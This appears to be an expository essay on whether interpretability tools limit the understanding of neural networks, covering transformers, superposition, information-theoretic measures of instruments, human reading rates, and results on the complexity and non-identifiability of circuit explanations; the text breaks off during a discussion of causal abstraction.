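# Interpretability tools as a bottleneck in understanding neural networks

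## The claim that measurement tools limit understanding

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its output by multiplying and adding a very large collection of numbers. Engineers choose the network's shape, the data and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers by adjusting them step by step until the outputs improve. The finished network may translate, write software or prove theorems, but the people who trained it usually do not know how it does so. Interpretability is the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs.

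Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record everything in it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a working brain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can log every internal value throughout training, along with any statistic derived from those values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the observations are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can change any part of the network at any moment. Yet they write that understanding "remains elusive". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the situation to gardening, in which a person can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

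The companies that build the largest models are no better placed to understand them. Every leading laboratory now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one practical reason for this work in a 2025 essay. He argued that developers who could look inside a model might systematically block the tricks that get it to break its rules, instead of discovering them one at a time.

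One view is that understanding neural networks requires better measuring tools, even if the data are complete. Judging that view requires some idea of what the numbers in the data are and why a full copy of them explains so little.

### One prompt, followed through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), a plain-language overview of the field, uses the example question "What is the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower?" The model first splits this text into about fifteen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers, or vector, in a table. The table's entries are weights, which are numbers that are set during training and determine what the network computes. They stay the same for every prompt. An activation is a vector that the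 network computes at one point while it processes a particular input, so a different question produces different activations.

The looked-up vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The model then applies a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at the positions it can look back to, turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds a mixture of "value" vectors in those proportions. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number (for instance, one that replaces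 negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole process as a sum. Let h₀ be the starting vector, and let aₖ and mₖ be what attention and the MLP add in layer k. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream after n layers is

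hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

The sum lets a researcher ask how much any one component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting answer is "the euro".

To answer, the model has to use the fact that the tower is in France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Astral Codex Ten describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers found "France" active inside the company's model Claude on a question like this one. When they replaced it with "China", the answer changed to suit China. The intermediate step therefore exists in the activations and affects the result, but copying the activations does not reveal where it is. For a short question of fifteen tokens, a small modern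 model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide produces 15 × 32 × 4,096 values, or nearly two million unlabeled numbers.

### Features and superposition

Early researchers tried labelling neurons one by one, but found that many respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with attention heads and adds that some representations seem to span several layers. Neurons, attention heads and layers are therefore poor units for explaining a network's behaviour. The residual stream is even harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual coordinates. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the individual numbers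 but leave the network's outputs the same.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation values. If "France" corresponds to a direction φ, projecting an activation onto φ measures how strongly "France" is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activation should push the model's behaviour towards France. Barez and colleagues call the general form of this idea the linear representation hypothesis. They treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because other researchers have found representations that single directions describe poorly.

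In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread". An observer who watches only neuron 1 cannot tell a cat from a chair. Three neurons form only three pairs, so they gain nothing from this arrangement, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. The code works only while few features are active at once, because a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, and so does a cat with some bread. Training does not record which combination stands for which feature, so anyone who wants to read the code must first work that out.

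Researchers have not settled whether large language models use superposition. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons for all its features. Feature-extraction methods can also return readable features when there is no superposition to undo, so a readable result is weak evidence that the assumption behind the method was correct.

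Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the missing knowledge using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation is matrix multiplication with known weights, and researchers know essentially everything about it, but they generally do not know the algorithm. The algorithm's variables are the features, unseen entities that researchers have to posit and then discover, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. On this view, researchers with a complete record of a network still have to infer its algorithm, and they need a procedure for doing so.

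### Interpretability and its mechanistic branch

Interpretability covers any attempt to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Some methods are relatively shallow, such as estimating which words of a prompt most influenced the answer. Mechanistic interpretability explains behaviour through internal mechanisms. Barez and colleagues require it to engage with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening, for instance by deleting a component or replacing an activation. Finding "France" in the activations only describes the model, whereas swapping it for "China" and watching the answer change is an intervention that supports a causal claim.

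Sharkey and colleagues instead emphasize how a network solves a general class of problems, including new cases. They define understanding a network's decision-making in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other goal such as controlling or improving it. A diagram that satisfies its readers but can't be used to predict anything does not meet this demanding standard.

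In their account, reverse engineering a network takes three steps: break it into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, the researcher must revise either the hypotheses or the division into parts. All of this work depends on instruments, meaning any procedure that turns a network's weights, activations or training history into a reading for a person or program. Researchers can hardly do without them at current model sizes, because inspecting features by hand has become impractical.

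### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), argued in a September 2022 essay, *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, that measurement tools of this kind probably limit progress. The essay is mainly about experiments and says little about neural networks.

Wentworth begins with a story about a startup where he once worked as a data scientist. The team tested changes to its sign-up pages and attributed the differences in results to design. Server logs later showed that loading delays mattered far more, and that changes in the delay had caused some of the largest effects attributed to design. Wentworth admits that he made up the figures in the story and says only the general outline is accurate. He concludes that most experiments do not measure what the experimenter intends,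 because some unrecognised factor drives the result.

The problem is worst for what he calls one-bit experiments, which answer a yes/no question and so provide at most one bit of information. One of his examples tests whether a network trained to reach a coin at the end of a video game level will still go to the coin when the coin is placed elsewhere. Neither answer would show what the network had been responding to.

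Wentworth proposes measuring many things at once. Correlation between two variables does not show which causes the other, but with three or more variables, causal inference can sometimes show the direction. He wants "a firehose of bits" from each experiment, like the data from a microscope or a server log. He cites Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter whose rats kept finding the same door in a corridor. The man repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor before he discovered that the rats were using the sound of the floor. The example fits the argument imperfectly, because the experimenter succeeded by removing one cue after another, which is a series of yes/no tests.

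Wentworth then draws on the history of science. Edward Jenner's controlled trial of the first vaccine produced only that vaccine, and almost a century passed before the next. Louis Pasteur's work with bacteria under the microscope then led to several in quick succession. Wentworth infers that new measuring devices are much more likely than individual experiments to be bottlenecks in science, and that for AI "we might predict that interpretability tools are a major bottleneck". He makes this prediction by analogy, without evidence from neural networks themselves. In a review of the essay, one reader also worries that the more variables a researcher measures, the more of them will correlate by chance. This worry is hard to dismiss when each prompt produces two million unlabelled numbers.

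### What makes an experiment high-bit

The advice to measure more things is hard to apply to neural networks because researchers can already record everything that happens inside them. If the volume of data were enough, researchers would have understood these networks long ago.

Mayer (2022), in *[Exploratory] What does it mean that an experiment is high bit?*, helps to locate the shortage. The short LessWrong post appeared fifteen days before Wentworth's essay, credits Wentworth with noticing the problem of low-bit experiments, and warns that it is unedited exploration. It divides an experiment into a setup, recorded observations and questions. Suppose someone trains a network and asks whether its weights are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. People would call this a low-bit experiment because the question has a yes/no answer. But the observation is the entire set of weights, which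 might answer many other questions, so "low-bit" here describes the question.

Mayer concludes that an experiment is low-bit when it cannot answer many useful questions. The researcher may not know the right questions, may have failed to record the right observations, or may have a setup that never produces them. In work on neural networks, much of the difficulty lies in processing observations to get answers, a step Mayer mentions only briefly. Recording them is seldom the obstacle. Counting the zeros in a network's weights is easy, but Mayer would rather know how the network structures its goals, and no comparably simple operation on the weights shows that.

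Interpretability tools process a network's raw activations into readings that people can use to answer questions about it. An instrument is high-bit if a single reading truthfully answers many questions of interest and takes a practical amount of effort to obtain. A raw copy of the activations does not qualify because it answers almost none of those questions without further processing. A tool that writes a fluent but false paragraph about the model's state does not qualify either, however much the paragraph seems to reveal. Neither does a method that takes a specialist a month per prompt. How to quantify "many questions" is a separate problem.

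### Four candidates for the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the research input whose improvement would speed up understanding the most if the other inputs stayed the same. An input can be scarce and useful without being the bottleneck, and removing one bottleneck may expose another.

There are four main candidates for the bottleneck in understanding neural networks. Instruments are the bottleneck if researchers lack tools that extract many relevant and trustworthy facts at once. Theory is the bottleneck if researchers do not know which quantities matter or what a correct explanation would look like. Inference is the bottleneck if they have plenty of measurements but draw conclusions that the measurements do not support. Human capacity is the bottleneck if the tools produce more true information than a person can absorb and use.

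Each candidate implies something different about what would happen if much better tools arrived tomorrow while everything else stayed the same.

| If the bottleneck is | Better tools alone would lead to |
|---|---|
| Instruments | A rapid rise in correct predictions and successful interventions, including on questions that nobody had in mind when building the tool |
| Theory | More catalogues of local facts, with little success at connecting them or extending them to new networks |
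| Sound inference | More explanations, many of which fail when someone tests them against known answers |
| The reader's capacity | A growing store of accurate readings that people leave unused until they have better summaries or automated help |

In practice the candidate bottlenecks overlap. Simon and colleagues name complexity, rather than opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning. An instrument might still help by reducing that complexity to a few meaningful variables, but building it might require a theory. Wentworth takes a similar position in *The Plan* (2023), his outline of a route to AI alignment. He wants to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction first, so that interpretability can work and generalise robustly.

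A burst of new findings after a new tool appears would also be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether they seem intuitively plausible rather than by rigorous testing, so the number of published explanations could rise whether or not they were correct. A more informative comparison would be to plant a fact in a network, give that network to two groups who don't know the fact, and let only one group use the new tool.

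## How to count what an instrument tells you

To call an instrument high-bit, we need a way to count how much we learn from its readings. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse communication, measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty answers provide 20 bits, enough to pick one item out of 2²⁰, or about a million.

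### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before making a measurement. If a question T has possible answers t, and the researcher gives each answer a probability p(t), the entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely answers has 3 bits, and a question with a certain answer has none. Now let R be the reading from an instrument. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the researcher has seen the reading. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

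I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's idea to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. His measure, which statisticians now call expected information gain, is the mutual information between the unknown fact and the result. It depends on what the experimenter believed beforehand, and a researcher can calculate it before running the experiment.

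Suppose a researcher is already 90% confident that a language model represents "France" when it answers the question about the Eiffel Tower's currency, and has a test that never errs. The expected gain is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

A "yes" would give only 0.15 bits, because the researcher expected it, while a "no" would give 3.3 bits. The average is low because the informative result is unlikely. Many of the yes/no experiments that Wentworth criticises therefore give well under one bit on average.

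Errors also reduce the information an instrument provides. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen property from activations. Suppose a probe classifies statements in the prompt as true or false, half the statements are true, and the probe errs 10% of the time on both true and false ones. For each statement, the researcher starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends up 90% sure, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A probe with 90% accuracy therefore provides 0.53 bits, only about half of the information needed.

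The two effects compound when the property is rare. If the property is present in only 10% of prompts, the expected gain from the same probe falls to 0.21 bits. An alarm is right only half the time, because false alarms from the many prompts without the property are as common as true alarms from the few with it. A researcher who sees an alarm becomes less certain, going from 90% confidence that the property is absent to an even chance. The gain comes from the cases when the probe raises no alarm, which lower the probability that the property is present to about 1%.

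### Ten million bits per token

The volume of data inside a model is enormous by comparison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The version with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. If each number takes up 16 bits, and the researcher saves the stream once per layer, one token position produces

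80 × 8,192 × 16 = 10,485,760 bits

The visible output at that position is one token from a vocabulary of 128,256, which the paper rounds to 128,000. A token can carry at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits, which is roughly 600,000 times less. Ordinary English carries even less, about 1 bit per character according to Zheng and Meister, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. A Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, so it typically carries about 4 bits.

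The ten million bits measure storage space, so these figures don't show that looking inside a model is hundreds of thousands of times more informative than looking at its output. For the fifteen-token question about the Eiffel Tower, the saved residual stream would take up about 157 million bits. The question consists of fifteen choices of at most 17 bits each, or at most 255 bits. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the question and the weights determine every activation, so there can't be more possible sets of activations than possible questions. Someone who has the weights can therefore learn at most 255 bits from the saved activations.

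A person who has both the weights and the question learns nothing from an instrument, in Shannon's sense. With unlimited computing power, this person could calculate every activation and any other fact that follows from the weights. The 90% confidence in the earlier example makes sense only for a researcher who has the weights but hasn't had time to work out what they imply.

### Why processing cannot add Shannon information

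The general rule behind this result is the data processing inequality. If c(R) is anything computed from R, then

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Processing data can lose information about T but cannot add any. For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph cannot recover facts about the scene that the blurred file lacked. Every interpretability tool processes activations or weights, so by this measure no tool's output can contain more information about T than the raw numbers do.

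Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to probes. Researchers had been training probes to read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the vectors inside language models. When a probe succeeded, they often concluded that the model had learned some grammar. Pimentel and colleagues considered BERT, a model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Let S be the sentence and T the grammatical property. BERT computes its vectors from S, so they cannot hold more information about T than S does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, then someone could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so they cannot hold less either:

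I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

If a network gives every sentence a unique vector, the vector must contain as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The assumption of unique vectors is mild if the vectors consist of real numbers with unlimited precision, which the proof assumes but real computers lack. A perfect probe would therefore score just as well on a network that scrambled the sentence reversibly as on one that had sorted its words by grammar. Pimentel and colleagues write that such a probe provides insights about language but none about the representation.

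Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. In English, the part of speech of a word has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's vectors reduced that to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39 bits. But the BERT probe did better in only five of the eleven languages tested and slightly worse in the other six. In theory, a perfect probe could not do worse with BERT's vectors, because they also determine which word is present. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data.

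The results bear on a dispute about how powerful a probe should be. John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued in 2019 that a powerful probe might learn the grammatical task by itself and so reveal little about the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the best-performing probe always gives the best estimate of mutual information. This is correct, but mutual information is the same for a scrambled sentence as for a sorted one, so a good estimate of it does not address Hewitt and Liang's worry. Pimentel and colleagues themselves end by recommending that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead.

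*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes one way to measure how easily a property can be extracted from vectors. In its setup, Alice has a set of vectors and their correct labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. The length of her message reflects both how well a probe can predict the labels and how much effort it takes to predict them that well. If the property is easy to extract, a short message is enough.

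### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to an observer's computational limits. Their example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could break the code, but an observer who can't break it learns almost nothing from them.

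To capture this difference, they begin with V, the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. A method f looks at an observation x and gives a probability to each possible answer y. It then pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 3.3 bits for a probability of 10%. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve:

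H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which seeing X lowers the penalty, compared with seeing nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, explains more carefully that the inequality still holds, because processing makes existing information more usable but creates none. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon's.

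The three-neuron code for "cat", "chair" and "bread" from the discussion of superposition shows how the measure works. If the three meanings are equally likely and only one occurs at a time, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An observer who can look only at neuron 1 gains 0.92 bits, because silence means "bread" but firing could mean either "cat" or "chair". A tool that reads all three neurons and prints the right word gives the observer the full 1.58 bits. The tool has added 0.66 bits of usable information without changing the network.

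The contribution of an interpretability instrument can therefore be defined in the same way. If X is the network's activations, t(X) is the tool's reading and Y is the answer to some question, then the tool contributes

I_V(t(X) → Y) − I_V(X → Y)

The second term is close to zero for a person looking at millions of unlabelled numbers, but it may be large for a program that can already decode them, in which case the same tool may add little. We can't calculate the exact value for a person, because nobody can list every prediction method a person could use. But researchers could estimate it by asking people for probabilities with and without the reading, and comparing the penalties.

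Usable information about a fact does not show whether the network uses that fact. A sufficiently powerful tool could reconstruct the sentence from the activations, parse it, and report a noun that the network never identified as one. Researchers need an intervention, such as the swap of "France" for "China", to rule this out. Better tools also cannot make every question answerable, since mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can answer certain questions about programs, even with full access to the code.

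### How fast people take in information

Someone eventually has to read what a tool produces, and people read slowly. Zheng and Meister reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second at about 1 bit each. The world record for memorising random binary digits is 5 bits per second, and the record for a shuffled deck of cards is 18. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so almost none of that information affects what a person does.

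The estimates for language are somewhat higher. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second. Coupé and colleagues recorded 170 people reading similar texts aloud in 17 languages, and multiplied each person's syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, given the one before it in the same word. Languages with less information per syllable were spoken faster. Zheng and Meister consider 39 bits too high, because the calculation leaves out much of the redundancy in language. They estimate listening at about 13 bits per second. Reading comes to 28–45 bits per second, because the eye rests on a spot for 200–250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters each time. Skimming is faster but reduces comprehension.

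A person taking in 10 bits per second would need twelve days to take in the ten million bits from one token position of Llama 3 70B, and half a year for the whole question about the Eiffel Tower. At 39 bits per second, one position would still take three days. A person can read a 100-word paragraph in 11–18 seconds.

Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, accepts the low figure for conscious tasks but expects much higher rates for unconscious ones such as walking. This objection makes little difference here, because studying an interpretability tool's output is a conscious task.

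Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a device connecting a brain to a computer can record more activity than software can decode into distinct states, and that the person can use and confirm only some of those states. Adding electrodes lets the device record more, but doesn't necessarily increase the number of states that software can decode or that the person can use and confirm. Interpretability is an extreme case of the same problem, because the recording is already complete and all the difficulty lies in decoding, using and confirming what it contains.

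Jiang also explains that a few words can convey so much because a speaker and a listener share a language, a situation and much background knowledge. A short sentence only has to point to the relevant part. "France" takes a second or less to read, but it brings to mind a currency, a capital and a location that the tool did not have to print. A reading in familiar terms can therefore be far more useful than an equally long one in unfamiliar terms. It also makes it easy for the reader to assume things that the network may not represent.

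### Four tests of a high-bit instrument

These measures suggest four tests: the range of possible readings, their relevance, their truth and the cost of reading them.

An instrument cannot supply more information than the entropy of its readings, which is limited by how many different readings it can give. A yes/no probe therefore provides at most 1 bit per reading. The information from several readings adds up fully only if the readings are independent. Separate probes for "France", "Paris" and "Europe" would overlap heavily, so together they would provide much less than three times as much information as one.

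An instrument can achieve a wide range by recording useless detail, so relevance matters too. Zheng and Meister face the same problem when they measure behaviour. The entropy of a person scratching a toe depends on whether the observer records the movement in centimetres or microns, and finer measurement can increase it without limit. They solve this by specifying a task. For typing, they count which key the typist chose and ignore whether the keystroke took 91 or 92 milliseconds. For an instrument, the task is to answer researchers' questions. Even then, bits do not measure importance, since one bit about whether a model intends to deceive its user may matter more than a thousand bits about its choice of synonyms.

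A tool's accuracy has a surprisingly large effect on how much information it provides. Suppose a tool makes ten independent yes/no claims about a model, each with even odds beforehand. If each claim is right 90% of the time, the ten provide 5.3 bits. If each is right 60% of the time, they provide only 0.3 bits. It takes about eighteen claims at 60% accuracy to provide as much information as one at 90%.

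This calculation assumes that the reader knows how reliable the tool is. If its claims are 60% reliable but the reader believes they are 90% reliable, the reader's average penalty is 1.42 bits per claim, compared with 1 bit for someone who ignores the claims. Overconfidence can thus turn a small gain from using the tool into a loss. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes a similar effect in single cases, where the usable information from one observation can be negative.

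Using a tool takes the reader's time, computation, any preparation such as collecting labelled examples, and the work of checking the output. A tool that produces a paragraph in a second is still slow to use if confirming the paragraph takes a week.

Three common types of reading perform very differently on these tests. A probe tests for one thing that its builder chose in advance. The builder can measure its error rate on labelled examples, but that rate may change on new kinds of input.

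A ranked list of words has a much wider range. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, averaged over many contexts. Ten words from Llama's vocabulary could in theory carry 170 bits, but "France", "French" and "Paris" tend to appear together, so the real figure is far lower. The reader also has to interpret each word, since "France" might stand for the country, its language or a topic in the prompt. There can be a separate list for every layer and position, which would make 1,200 lists for the Eiffel Tower question (80 layers times 15 positions). At ten words per list and five letters per word, that is 60,000 letters, which would take over twenty minutes to read even at the fastest normal reading speed.

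A paragraph can express relations that a list of words cannot, such as "the model suspects that the question is a trick". Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce such paragraphs by using one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A 100-word paragraph carries about 500 bits at 1 bit per character, though many of those bits concern phrasing. The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation, because the false statements they produce look the same as true ones.

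| Test | Probe | Ranked word list | Paragraph of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | At most 1 bit for a yes/no property | Up to 170 bits for ten words, much less in practice | About 500 bits for 100 words, including phrasing |
| Relevance | High for the chosen question, none for others | Mixed; may reveal things nobody asked about | Mixed; can also express relations |
| Truth | Easy to measure on labelled examples | The scores are exact, but their meaning needs interpretation | Hard to judge from the text alone |
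| Cost of reading | Seconds, after preparing labelled data | Seconds per list, but many lists per prompt | Under 20 seconds, plus the time to check it |

By these tests, a paragraph could be the most or least informative of the three, depending almost entirely on how much of it is true.

### The precision of an interpretation

Whether a reading is true depends partly on how exact it has to be. The statement that a direction in activation space represents "France" may be accurate enough to predict that the model will answer "the euro", but too crude to predict the exact probability it gives that answer. The essay *Dmitry's Koan* argues that a neural network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision.

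The essay describes two absurd extremes. At one, a researcher explains a large language model by counting which words tend to follow which short sequences of words. Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Word counts account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a state-of-the-art model. For example, if an untrained model scores 17 bits per token, a trained one 4 and the word counts 6, the counts account for 11 of the 13 bits of improvement, or 85%. But the remaining two bits contain nearly everything that makes the trained model impressive.

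At the other extreme, the researcher tries to explain every digit of every weight. Much of that detail comes from noise in the data, the particular examples in the training set, and random choices during training. Networks also memorise individual passages, each of which lowers the loss a little. A complete account would have to include the mechanism behind every memorised passage, however obscure its source.

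*Dmitry's Koan* proposes a way to choose a point between these extremes and test a finding there. Starting from the trained network, the researcher randomly searches nearby weight settings for one with a somewhat higher loss. The search tends to find networks that keep the most general mechanisms and lose specialised ones, such as memorised quotations. The researcher then repeats the experiment on this degraded network. If the finding still holds, it probably concerns a general mechanism. The compute required for the search is somewhere between that of a round of extra training and that of training the network again.

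The essay presents this as a proposal and reports no experiments of its own. It also says that loss may be the wrong scale, especially for models trained further after learning to predict text, because such training changes the loss unpredictably. Other methods also need a stated scale. For instance, a probe that sorts statements into true and false may be 90% accurate and still reveal nothing about how confident the model is in each one.

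## What mathematical results say full access cannot settle

How much information a researcher can use depends on their computing power, which is limited. Mathematical work on neural networks has identified two more specific obstacles. Some questions about a fully visible network take too long to answer, and others have many answers that pass every available test.

### Questions that take too long to answer

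*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if the network still produces the same output after a researcher deletes every neuron outside the circuit. Researchers look for small sufficient circuits because they are short descriptions of how the network does something. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try one by one, but there might be a faster way to search.

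Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve it for every network if P ≠ NP. That conjecture is unproved, but nearly all computer scientists accept it. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If the time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, doubling that number makes the search take eight times as long. If the time grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of neurons, adding one neuron doubles it. "Intractable" here means that every efficient method fails on some networks, though one may still work on most of them.

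The problem gets harder if the circuit has to work on all possible inputs. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input may take far too long, because each yes/no variable added to the input doubles the number of cases. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit for all inputs belongs to a harder class of problems. They say this partly explains why circuits that look right on a test set can fail elsewhere.

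| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the output alone | Intractable | Intractable, in a harder class |
| A few neurons whose deletion changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| A few neurons whose activations, copied from another input, bring that input's output with them | Intractable | Intractable |
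| A few neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | Efficient | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Efficient | Unknown |

Finding small sufficient circuits remains hard even in networks with few layers, and even when a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable. But it is easy to find a sufficient circuit with one essential neuron. A researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the last neuron deleted is essential to it, though other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary. A widely used automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 works roughly this way. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the method often finds something interesting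 because it solves this easier problem.

These proofs count against one version of the claim that tools are the bottleneck, because they show that no tool can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network. More modest tools remain possible, and the networks that people train may be easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, such as many redundant circuits, but think the evidence so far is against it. They note that existing search methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that do not reproduce the model's behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since the methods may be poor.

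Practical experience also gives a reason not to read too much into the proofs. Researchers can translate the search for a small sufficient circuit on one input into satisfiability, the problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also intractable in the worst case, but existing software often solves it reasonably well.

### Many explanations for one small network

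Even a complete search may leave a researcher with more than one explanation of a network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input combinations, so they could test every case and list every candidate explanation.

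A network could compute XOR in several ways. It might check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and then combine the results. Both methods always give the same outputs, but their intermediate steps differ, so they are incompatible accounts of what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues tried two common research strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour and then interpret it. In one XOR network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations. The other is to propose an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its variables. This produced 159 mappings between algorithm and network that passed the tests. Larger networks tended to have more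 explanations, while training on several tasks at once reduced the number. A network trained on images of handwritten digits also had multiple explanations.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that in language models, too, researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they analyse the model.

The counts probably exaggerate the problem, since some of the explanations may differ only trivially. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Merging equivalent explanations would shorten the list but give no basis for choosing between accounts with different intermediate steps. For the XOR network, recording more data would not help either, because the researchers already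 had all of it.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions meant to settle such disputes depend on a choice about how to read the activations. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the Eiffel Tower question first finds the country and then looks up its currency. To test this, a researcher can take the part of the activation that supposedly stores the country from a question about a Chinese landmark and copy it into the Eiffel Tower question, replacing "France" with "China". The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory behind these tests, in which an algorithm explains a network if both respond the same way to corresponding changes.

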